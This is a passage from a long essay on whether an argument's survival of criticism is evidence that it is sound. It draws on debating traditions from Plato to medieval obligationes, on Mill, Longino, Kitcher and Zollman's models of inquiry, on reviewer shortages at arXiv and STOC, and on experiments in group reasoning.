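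The history of repairs is evidence too. If critics have quickly refuted six versions of a definition, and the seventh differs only in having one more clause, it will probably be refuted too. The seventh has better prospects if its proponents have worked out why the others failed. But if the critics relied on concept-stretching, even a long list of refutations may be only weak evidence against the original claim.

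A claim can also gain authority because people stop attacking it. Lakatos, drawing on the historian Árpád Szabó, says that Greek mathematicians first put forward "the whole is greater than the part" as a provocative claim, against the followers of Parmenides and Zeno. Later mathematicians found it so obvious that they often left it unstated. The principle had lasted about two thousand years by the time Galileo and Leibniz puzzled over infinite collections, but for much of that time hardly anyone seems to have tried to refute it.

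## How have debating traditions separated seeking truth from seeking victory?

A philosopher who redefines a term to escape a counterexample may be trying to get a theory right or only trying not to lose. Several cultures have held organised debates with explicit rules for what counts as a loss, and the people who wrote about those rules knew that a skilled debater can win with a false claim. How strongly a win supports a claim depends on those rules.

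### Refuting every answer

In Plato's dialogue *Euthydemus*, the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus used to teach fighting in armour and now teach arguing. Socrates reports that they can refute any statement, whether true or false. The Greeks called arguing to win *eristic*. Euthydemus asks a boy called Cleinias whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant, and Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will be refuted whichever answer he gives.

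Cleinias says that the wise learn. Euthydemus gets him to agree that learners don't yet know what they are learning, so the ignorant must be the ones who learn. Dionysodorus immediately asks which boys learn what the grammar-master dictates. Cleinias says the wise ones do, contradicting himself again.

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* uses nearly the same argument as an example of ambiguity. The Greek word for "learn" can mean acquiring knowledge, or understanding something by using knowledge one already has. The ignorant learn in the first sense, because they acquire knowledge they didn't have before, and the wise learn in the second, as when boys who know their letters understand the dictation. Each brother picked the sense in which the boy's latest answer was false. Neither refuted him by Aristotle's standard, which requires a real refutation to contradict the answerer's actual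 claim, and not just the words, in the same respect and at the same time.

Aristotle lists thirteen ways to make an argument that only appears to refute, six that depend on language and seven that don't. An example of one of the seven is the argument that Coriscus is different from Socrates, and Socrates is a man, so Coriscus is different from a man. Aristotle says amateurs often defeat experts with arguments of this type, because the experts aren't practised at drawing the necessary distinctions.

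If the brothers can refute true and false statements equally well, and the audience can't see through the trick, then their refuting a statement is no evidence against it. Socrates also asks questions until people contradict themselves, but in this dialogue he explains the two senses of "learn" to Cleinias. He compares the brothers' tricks to pulling away a stool when someone is about to sit down. Even an honest Socratic refutation shows only that the thesis conflicts with the person's other answers, which may themselves be false.

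### Who is to blame for a defeat?

In Aristotle's *Topics*, the questioner tries to draw out the most extravagant paradoxes that follow from the answerer's position. The answerer tries to make these paradoxes seem the fault of the position rather than of the person defending it. Aristotle recognises that the answerer can go wrong either by choosing a bad position or by defending a good one badly. A spectator who knows only that the answerer lost can't tell which mistake led to the loss.

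Some of Aristotle's advice limits evasion. He thinks the answerer should grant particular cases that are true and generally accepted. If the questioner then generalises from several of them, the answerer should look for a counterexample, and Aristotle considers it bad-tempered to block the generalisation without one. For instance, someone who has agreed that trained pilots steer best and trained doctors heal best can't just refuse to agree that training helps in every craft. A false generalisation will still get through if the answerer can't think of an exception in time.

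Aristotle also tells answerers to try attacking their own thesis before they defend it, and to avoid positions most people reject, such as the view that everything is in motion. The second piece of advice is better for winning than for finding the truth. Questioners argue from generally accepted premises, so someone defending a true thesis is likely to lose if it conflicts with common opinion, as the claim that the earth moves did in Aristotle's Athens.

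Aristotle seems to have known that these rules suited contests better than inquiry. In a competition, he says, the questioner must appear to be affecting the answerer, who must appear unaffected. But he notes that nobody had yet worked out what an answerer should do when people are investigating a question together.

### A fence of thorns

The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the founding text of an Indian school of philosophy focused on logic and knowledge, distinguishes three kinds of debate. *Vāda* is friendly discussion aimed at the truth. Suitable partners include one's teacher, pupils and companions, provided they are free from envy (quoted in Sudo, 2020). *Jalpa* is disputation aimed at victory. *Vitaṇḍā*, or wrangling, is like *jalpa* except that one side attacks without trying to prove any thesis of its own.

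*Futile and false rejoinders* (Prets 2001) explains that the two hostile forms of debate use the same methods of proof as friendly discussion but add quibbles, rejoinders called *jātis*, and grounds of defeat. In the standard example of a quibble, someone says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one, and the opponent objects that the boy has only one, because *nava* can also mean "nine". A *jāti* often relies on a superficial similarity. If someone argues that sound is impermanent because it is produced, like a pot, the opponent may answer that sound must be permanent because it has no body, like the sky. Modern scholars have called *jātis* tricks too, but Prets questions whether the early authors thought of them that way.

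The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists 22 grounds of defeat. A debater can lose by contradicting the thesis or giving a fallacious reason, but also by falling silent, repeating a point needlessly or breaking off the debate claiming other business. Failing to point out one of the other side's faults is also a ground of defeat, which gives both debaters a reason to look for mistakes. But several of the rules test composure and memory, so a debater who has a sound argument but falls silent will lose.

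The Nyāya school valued truth but also taught people to quibble. The *Nyāya-sūtra* compares the hostile forms of debate to the thorny branches that farmers put around seedlings. Prets (2003), in *Parley, reason and rejoinder*, says these forms are meant to protect the school's true ideas, not to acquire knowledge. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* quotes a passage that allows even a dispassionate person to use them sometimes to protect what honest people know.

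This defence has some merit. Cleinias might have given up a true belief because of the brothers' trick, and a quick reply in kind could have prevented this. But quibbling can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone who has beaten every opponent this way has given spectators no reason to accept the thesis, and may have driven away a critic who had found a real flaw. The defence works only for people who already know they are right, and they can't have learned that from winning at *jalpa*.

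The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti wanted to exclude all tricks. He said the purpose of debate was to investigate the truth, and he replaced the long list of grounds of defeat with a general rule. Roughly, the proponent loses by failing to give a proper proof, and the critic loses by failing to point out a genuine fault. Tillemans's *Introduction* (2008) to a collection on Buddhist argumentation explains that, from Dharmakīrti on, Buddhist theorists held that a good reason must be sound and that the opponent must know it is, so an opponent's failure to answer was not enough.

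This ties defeat much more closely to the quality of the argument, though someone still has to recognise a genuine fault. It is also unclear how closely debaters followed such rules. Tillemans says the little evidence we have suggests that actual debates in India were not very formal or rigorous. Some stories about famous debates involve magic, which the Buddhist accounts treat as cheating.

### Three permitted answers

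Tibetan monks developed a stricter form of debate, in which a challenger draws consequences from a defender's statements. According to the Asia Society's *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, the defender's permitted answers include denying the reason, denying that it implies the conclusion, and accepting the conclusion.

Suppose a defender has said that sound is permanent, that permanent things are not produced, and that sound is produced. The challenger says, "It follows that sound is not produced, because it is permanent." Denying the reason means taking back the first statement, denying the implication means taking back the second, and accepting the conclusion contradicts the third. In the Geluk school, a defender who loses has to take off his hat, and the challenger may grab it if he doesn't.

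The fixed answers make it hard to hide a contradiction behind a vague reply. However, a defender who keeps his hat has shown only that his answers were consistent, or that the challenger missed an inconsistency. In Geluk colleges, both sides have learned from the same books. *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges* describes how students memorise large parts of a manual, hear their teacher comment on it, and then debate it in the courtyard. If the manual contains a mistake that everyone in the college thinks is obviously true, both sides may miss it. Geluk teachers disagree about whether debate is a real, if limited, form of inquiry or just a useful way to teach.

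### Defending a claim that everyone knows is false

Medieval European logicians went further in separating defence from truth. In the disputations called *obligationes* (obligations), the respondent usually had to defend a claim that both sides knew was false. For example, the opponent might tell someone in Oxford to maintain "You are in Rome", and then put forward other statements one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out the rules that Walter Burley gave in about 1302. In simplified form, the respondent must:

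- grant anything that follows from the assigned claim together with the answers so far;
- deny anything that conflicts with them;
- answer everything else truthfully, as far as he knows.

*Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) treats medieval obligationes, a form of disputation, as a game. The respondent loses by conceding a contradictory set of statements, and the opponent loses if time runs out first.

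Suppose the assigned claim is "You are in Rome" and the opponent's first statement is "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This statement neither follows from the assigned claim nor conflicts with it, and it is true because the respondent is in Oxford, so he grants it. The next statement, "You are a bishop," follows from the assigned claim and the statement he has just granted, so he has to grant it too. He is now committed to being a bishop in Rome, even though he has followed the rules correctly. If the opponent had started with "You are a bishop," the respondent should have denied it.

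A respondent who follows Burley's rules can always avoid losing, as long as the assigned claim is possible. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, credits this observation to Dutilh Novaes. If a set of answers is consistent, then for any new statement, either the statement or its denial can be added without causing a contradiction. If both caused a contradiction, the set would already have been inconsistent. A perfect respondent can therefore defend either "You are in Rome" or "You are in Oxford" indefinitely, so surviving the questions is no evidence for either claim.

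Real respondents make mistakes, perhaps more often when the claim they are defending is false. An anonymous treatise from the 1330s, which Read quotes, says that a good respondent needs to remember his answers just as a liar needs a good memory. Someone who accurately reports facts he knows won't contradict himself, even if he doesn't keep track of what he has said. AI debate relies on a related hope about falsehoods. But defending the truth is less of an advantage in philosophy, where someone with a true thesis probably has a few false beliefs as well, and a good questioner can use those to produce a contradiction.

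Logicians disagreed about when a respondent had lost. In the 1330s Roger Swyneshed proposed checking each statement against only the assigned claim, not the other answers. An older version of the encyclopedia's article gives his example of someone sitting in Oxford who has to defend "You are in Rome or you are running." Under Swyneshed's rules, he should grant this, then that he is not in Rome, and then that he is not running. These three statements can't all be true. Burley's rules would have required him to deny the last one.

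According to Read, no record of an actual *obligatio* survives, only discussions of the theory. Read thinks *obligationes* were exercises in logic, while other historians have suggested that they were a way to reason about what would happen if something false were true. The participants were not trying to find out whether the assigned claim was true, such as whether the respondent was in Rome, so it would be a mistake to criticise *obligationes* for failing to establish it.

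### Letting a master decide

Medieval universities had another format, the disputed question, for questions that people did want to answer. According to *Questioning Authority in Medieval Theology*, an opponent raised difficulties, a respondent offered a preliminary solution, and a master presided and gave the final answer. Assigning someone to object, as the Catholic Church later did with its devil's advocate, can produce objections that nobody in the room believes. Because the master decided, a debater couldn't settle the question just by confusing the other side.

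But the master was not a neutral judge. The opponent and respondent were normally his own students, and he often wrote the only account of the debate. Olga Weijers, a historian who contributed a chapter to Coda's *Insegnare e disputare* (2023), says that masters no doubt often favoured their own conclusions and cut down what the other speakers had said. Some surviving texts may not record a debate at all, because the disputed question also became a format for writing treatises. So when a text answers every objection it presents, we usually can't tell whether the author left others out.

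In his preface to the same volume, Gianfranco Fioravanti describes later texts that grew to monstrous lengths, in which masters sometimes seemed keener to display their skill than to reach a truth. Students could also learn to defend an answer without learning why it was right. Weijers mentions a textbook for arts students, apparently for exam preparation, that mostly refutes objections the examiners might raise and contains almost no arguments for the correct answers.

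## Under what social conditions does open criticism find errors?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we are entitled to rely on a belief only if everyone is free to attack it. He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. He wrote that the only safeguard for our best-founded beliefs is "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill thought that people who keep this invitation open have done the best they can, though this doesn't make their beliefs certain.

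An open invitation to criticize will expose errors only if critics take it up, other people hear them, and those who hear them respond to good reasons. Mill knew that any of these conditions could fail. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced a man to 21 months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate. The survival of Christian doctrine in England was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because some of its critics had good reason to keep quiet. Mill also called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always defeats persecution. He thought truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it, which may take centuries.

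Mill thought that 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging any question that isn't self-evident. He also thought that most people trust the opinion of "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or class.

The effects of these failures multiply. In the earlier example, each of ten critics had a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw. Suppose that each has only a 50 percent chance of examining the argument, that half of those who find a flaw get a hearing, and that half of those who get a hearing convince anyone. Each critic then has a 2.5 percent chance of refuting an unsound argument, and survival raises confidence that the argument is sound from 30 percent to only 36 percent, instead of 80 percent.

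Mill says that even when everyone is invited to disprove a belief, we are still far from certainty if nobody tries, or if somebody tries and fails. But a competent critic's failed attempt is usually stronger evidence for the belief than the absence of any attempt.

### Longino's four conditions

In her book *The Fate of Knowledge*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino set out the norms a community needs for criticism to work. *Science, Values, and Democracy* (2021) lists them as publicly recognised venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority.

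If there are no venues for publishing criticism, an objection may be familiar to everyone who discusses the subject informally but missing from the published record. Someone who relies on that record will then overestimate how well the argument has withstood criticism.

If people publish objections but nobody takes them into account, an argument's survival mainly shows that opinion is settled. Von Neumann's proof, for example, kept its reputation even though leading physicists had conceded the main point of Hermann's objection.

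If critics and defenders don't share any standards, a defender can dismiss every objection as irrelevant, a critic can claim victory whatever the reply, and people will disagree about whether the argument has survived. But the mistake may be in something everyone accepts, as it was when Kant and his readers took Euclid's geometry for granted, so people also need to be able to criticise the standards they share.

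Equality of authority means that an objection shouldn't fail just because a junior person raised it. If objections do fail for that reason, famous people's arguments will survive too easily. Longino calls the equality "tempered", and Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* describes it as equality among the qualified. If every objection counted equally, however little the critic knew, sound arguments would be rejected more often because of false refutations. But it is hard to decide who is qualified, because people who share an assumption may consider anyone who questions it incompetent.

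Longino also wants a community to contain people with different background assumptions, because people notice an assumption more easily when they don't share it. According to *Two Millian Arguments*, she interprets Mill this way and argues that free discussion can overcome bias by exposing such assumptions to criticism. But Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, has argued that in some fields political and epistemological inequalities bias research towards conclusions that threaten underprivileged groups, and that Mill's own principles support limiting inquiry there. If he is right about the bias, surviving criticism is weak evidence for those conclusions. But limiting inquiry might also discourage the people who would have refuted them.

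Longino's conditions seem right, but they mostly concern what happens once somebody has an objection. A community could meet them all and still have few people looking for flaws in a view that nearly everyone accepts.

### Keeping unpopular theories alive

People working on a rival view often have the most reason to look for such flaws. Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community may do better if some members pursue a theory that the evidence is against. He imagines that the evidence slightly favours the phlogiston theory of burning until an experiment by Lavoisier tips it slightly the other way. If all chemists followed the evidence, they would all change sides as soon as they heard. Kitcher thinks that anyone in charge of chemistry would want some of them to change more slowly.

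Joseph Priestley held on to the phlogiston theory, probably for longer than was reasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists kept working on continental drift although geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Only the geologists turned out to be right, but Kitcher thinks both scientific communities were better off for having people who persisted.

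In his model, researchers have two methods for solving a problem, and at most one will work. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are 20 researchers, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of a solution is 49 percent. If 11 use it and 9 use the other, the chance is about 70 percent, the highest that any split gives.

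If every researcher chooses the more promising method, they will all choose the same one. But if they want a prize for the solution, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, they will avoid a crowded method. With these numbers they split 14 to 6, which gives a 68 percent chance of a solution. Ambition can therefore bring a community close to the best division of researchers between the methods.

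Some methods make little progress until enough people use them, so nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving the whole staff to such a method at once, but a philosopher who wants to revive an abandoned position usually has no staff.

Kitcher also assumes that researchers can recognise a correct solution. When he applies the model to theories, he further assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is correct, which he calls very optimistic. This second assumption is close to the belief that surviving criticism shows a theory to be true, so the model can't support that belief. The model does give a reason to want critics working from several positions.

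### When sharing results misleads a group

Members of a group can also stop disagreeing too soon because they share what they find. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one.

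The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a 40 percent chance if the new treatment was better and a 60 percent chance if it was worse. When all four researchers see both results and update by Bayes' theorem, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. These are all below 0.5, so everyone goes back to the old treatment. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

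If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, her own result would have lowered her probability only to about 0.56. She would have tried the new treatment again and might have found out that it was better.

Zollman simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results were less likely to settle on the better treatment than groups arranged in a circle, where people saw only their two neighbours' results. But when the fully connected groups did settle on the better treatment, they did so much faster. Among all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable.

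In this model a group can permanently abandon a good new treatment but can't permanently keep a bad one, because the people using the bad treatment keep learning about it. The closest parallel in philosophy is a false refutation. Everyone hears about an impressive objection and gives up the position, and then nobody has much reason to look for the mistake in the objection. Something similar could happen to an accepted argument if people stopped examining it.

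*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. In groups of ten who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and vanished at 0.525 and above. Larger groups also had little to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and the circle 100 percent, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. The circle's advantage matters only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options.

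Philosophy may not fall within that range, even though its questions are also hard. The problem is hard in the model because the data are noisy, and philosophers seldom abandon a view because of an unlucky series of trials. The model better supports a general warning about agreeing too early than particular advice on how much philosophers should talk to each other.

The best-known historical example is also doubtful. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and many writers, including Zollman, have blamed his study for turning researchers away from the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched articles from the decade before the study. Terms containing "acid" appeared about 14.6 times per article and those containing "bacter"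 about 0.4 times, so researchers had apparently already abandoned the theory. They add that wide circulation exposes a mistaken result to more critics as well as more believers, and that other clear examples may be hard to find. There is some experimental evidence for the effect. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes groups that found the best solution more often when their members couldn't communicate.

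Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping people uninformed, such as having some researchers stubbornly continue to investigate both options. This seems right for philosophy, where people can't answer objections that are hidden from them. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps a community diverse, including stubbornness, can also delay its agreement on a successful theory.

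### How well does academic philosophy do?

Academic philosophy has plenty of venues, and a young philosopher can build a reputation by refuting a famous argument, which gives well-known arguments some protection against neglect. But journals want new results, and a report that someone checked an argument carefully and found nothing wrong is hardly publishable. So when an argument has no known refutation, the published record seldom shows whether many people have checked it carefully or nobody has.

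Philosophers also gain more from defending their views than from giving them up. Someone known for a position can publish a reply to each new objection, but might get only one short note out of conceding. This incentive keeps people defending unpopular positions, as Kitcher would want, and protects some true ones from mistaken objections. It also helps unsound arguments survive, particularly if the defender knows the literature better than anyone judging the reply.

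Refereeing involves a similar trade-off. Editors send papers to specialists, who are more likely than others to notice an ordinary mistake. But people often specialise in a subject because they find its main assumptions plausible, and a paper attacking those assumptions may strike them as missing the point. For example, specialists in philosophy of religion are much more sympathetic to theism than other philosophers, so the two groups could judge a paper on the argument from evil differently. If the specialists reject it, the objection may never reach anyone else.

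Even published criticism may go unread, because people with little time tend to read famous authors and colleagues they know. This is sensible as a rule, but it means that good objections by unknown writers, or in other languages, can go unanswered for years. It is worth checking whether an argument's defenders have replied to its best critics, including those who are not well known.

### The shortage of readers

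Critics' attention has become scarcer. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, mainly in mathematics, physics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions per author are also rising sharply, partly because of AI tools, so the extra papers probably don't bring as many extra readers.

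In October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) complains that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. That is a real drawback, but posting papers faster would not get them tested sooner.

Conferences are under the same pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. For 2027, it limited each author to five submissions because the programme committee feared that it could not discuss a flood of papers properly, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. It still received 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. With the earlier number of submissions, a committee of that size would have had about 8 per member.

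Authors must also record a talk explaining their work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper rejected for that reason could be correct, though the rule may be a reasonable way to save time. STOC also made submissions public partly so that reviewers could get help from language models, which may relieve the shortage if the models are good critics.

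These figures are not about philosophy, but AI tools can write philosophy papers too, and philosophers can't leave the checking to a program that verifies proofs. Suppose the earlier example had 2,000 arguments instead of 1,000, with 30 percent still sound, but critics had no more time in total. If each argument gets five critics instead of ten, confidence that a surviving argument is sound should fall from 80 percent to 57 percent.

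Readers don't divide their attention equally, though. If half the arguments still get ten critics each and the rest get none, all 1,000 unread arguments survive, including 700 unsound ones. Someone who can't tell which arguments were read should then be only 44 percent confident that a surviving argument is sound, and someone who knows that an argument wasn't read should stay at 30 percent.

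## On which problems does group argument lead to the right answer?

A critic who finds a flaw in an argument still has to convince other people that it is a flaw, and this is harder for some kinds of problems than for others. If one member of a committee notices a mistake in a sum, the others can check it and will soon agree. But if one juror thinks the defendant is innocent and eleven don't, she may be right but have no way to prove it.

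The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called problems with a demonstrably correct answer *intellective* and problems without one *judgmental*. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, treat this as a difference of degree, because few tasks fully meet the four conditions for demonstrability that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986:

1. The group agrees on a system, such as arithmetic, for working out the answer.
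2. The members have enough information to work it out within that system.
3. At least one member knows the correct answer and is able and willing to demonstrate it.
4. The others can recognise a correct answer when they see it.

Jurors often fail to meet these conditions, because they weigh the same evidence by different standards and the evidence may not settle the question.

### How many members have to be right?

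On algebra problems, a group usually reaches the right answer if one member proposes it (psychologists call this "truth wins"). On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, two members usually have to propose it ("truth-supported wins"). On judgmental tasks, the group tends to adopt the larger faction's answer, whether or not it is right.

A group's chance of being right can depend heavily on how many of its members must first find the answer alone. Suppose each member of a five-person group has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The group will be right 67 percent of the time if one correct member is enough, 26 percent if it takes two, and 6 percent if it takes three.

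Laughlin also studied a task that combines both kinds of problem. The experimenter thinks of a rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", and the group tries to discover it by proposing cards and hearing whether they fit. Members can demonstrate that a suggested rule conflicts with the cards so far. But when several rules fit, groups often test the one with the most supporters. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared four-person groups with four people working separately. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at avoiding rules that the evidence had excluded, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct rule.

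### Wason's four cards

The best-known example of a group gain comes from a task that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the letter behind the 4 doesn't matter.

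David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this task in 1998. Of those who worked alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If a group succeeded only when it had a member who could have solved the task alone, about 40 percent of groups should have succeeded. Some groups may therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But only 32 students worked alone, so the 9 percent figure may be too low. If the true rate for individuals was 20 percent, as some other experiments suggest, about 70 percent of groups would have had a member who could solve the task alone.

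Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Success rates rose from 9 to 50 percent in one by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, and from 20 to 63 percent in one by Hugo Mercier and others. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which people estimated how well individuals and groups would do on Wason's task. Most people, even specialists, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

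### Arguments or confidence?

People with the right answer might persuade others by sounding surer of it, not by having better arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by giving people a single printed argument that didn't show how confident its author was. In one of their problems, people have to work out the price of a ball that is $1 cheaper than a bat, when the two come to $1.10 in total. The right answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting. On this and two similar problems, students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In 35 other cases, students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and none changed their minds.

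Another experiment used this puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39 percent switched after reading a good argument. The more confident half were about as likely to switch as the rest.

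The researchers then had students discuss the puzzle in groups of three to five. The proportion with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. Eleven groups contained someone who had already solved it, and all eleven reached the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had started with a wrong one. Many students could then solve new puzzles of the same kind alone, so they had apparently understood the argument and not just deferred to someone.

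Trouche and colleagues left out one group that chose "cannot be determined" even though a member had solved the puzzle. Its members had argued that some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried. Even a logic puzzle's answer is demonstrable only if everyone interprets its terms the same way.

Other researchers have found that confidence matters more. When Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems, 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (Aramovich and Larson, 2013) found that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they lacked confidence. On multiple-choice problems, some people may have only guessed the right answer and have no argument for it. Trouche and colleagues therefore counted an answer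 as correct in their group experiments only if the person could justify it.

Their own results include an exception. They asked ten-year-olds how much a collector makes by buying a stamp for €60, selling it for €70, buying it back for €80 and selling it for €90. The answer is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than it sold for feels like a loss. Of 13 groups with a member who had solved this problem, only 8 got it right. Perhaps the children who had solved it could not explain why €10 was wrong. A philosophical critic can likewise have a correct objection but be unable to explain why the mistaken premise seems plausible.

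### How far can a right answer spread?

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave the bat-and-ball and Linda problems to 12 groups of 11 to 25 students. In six groups the students could talk to their neighbours, and in the other six they could only look at each other's answers. Talking spread the right answer through a group even when only 2 of 14 people had it at first. Looking at neighbours' answers did not speed up its spread. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and everyone was still wrong at the end.

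In further experiments with the Linda puzzle, Claidière and colleagues gave people an argument for the right answer, asked those it convinced to write their own, and passed these on to new people. After eight rounds, the arguments were still about as convincing as at the start. Nobody changed their answer when told only that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer. When the experimenters told people the right answer without an argument, 39 percent of those who had been wrong accepted it, but only about a third of those who accepted it could explain it properly.

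If a group agrees on a problem like this after a discussion, that is good evidence that its answer is right, because a bad argument rarely persuades anyone who understands the problem. But these problems take only a minute or two to explain, and people have little reason to mind being wrong about them.

### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

Jurors usually have to vote without conclusive proof. In the 1960s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 American juries. When most but not all jurors first voted to convict, the jury convicted 86 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for acquittals was 91 percent. The majority may often have been right, but these figures would look much the same if it had often been wrong. Levine and Smith note that a larger faction has more arguments and speaking time, and that people feel insecure in a minority.

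Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In an experiment published in 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had more than 500 six-person mock juries consider cases about punitive damages. In 27 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much money as its most generous member had favoured before the discussion. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, groups that leaned towards severity became more severe and groups that leaned towards leniency became more lenient.

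Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie later held discussions of climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in two Colorado cities. People in liberal Boulder generally became more liberal and people in conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Where the two groups moved in opposite directions, they can't both have been moving towards the truth.

Groups also tend to neglect what only one member knows. In a typical experiment, most of the facts favour job candidate A, but each is known to only one member, while everyone knows the facts favouring B. Such groups often choose B because they mostly discuss and repeat what they all knew already. Similarly, philosophers at a seminar may spend the hour on a familiar objection and mention a new one only once. Levine and Smith report that this bias is weaker when people think the task has a demonstrably correct answer, and when the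 discussion goes on for some time.

### Are people better at judging other people's arguments?

Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they said that people are biased and lazy when producing reasons for their own views, but much more objective and demanding when evaluating other people's reasons. Mercier therefore expects discussion to work best when people disagree, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that they need common incentives, such as all wanting the right answer.

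In 2016 Trouche, Mercier and others tricked people into evaluating their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected their own argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. This is strong evidence that people too easily overlook their own mistakes, at least on short logic problems.

People can also be biased when they judge other people's arguments and evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. The participants were demanding mainly when the conclusion was unwelcome. A group of such people would give a popular argument little scrutiny and might wrongly reject a sound but unpopular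 one.

Groups may also benefit from something other than exchanging arguments. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned to solve Wason's task about as well. They attribute this to feedback about payoffs and to the pooling of information. Their result doesn't undermine the evidence that good arguments persuade people, but it suggests that some of what groups learn could come from other sources. Philosophers can't replace discussion with similar auctions, because the payoffs depend on an agreed right answer, which questions such as free will lack.

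### Where philosophical objections fall

A single philosophical paper can contain both kinds of problem. Anyone who can follow simple arithmetic and a short deduction can check that the four claims in Parfit's argument about population are inconsistent, but after four decades philosophers still disagree about which one to give up.

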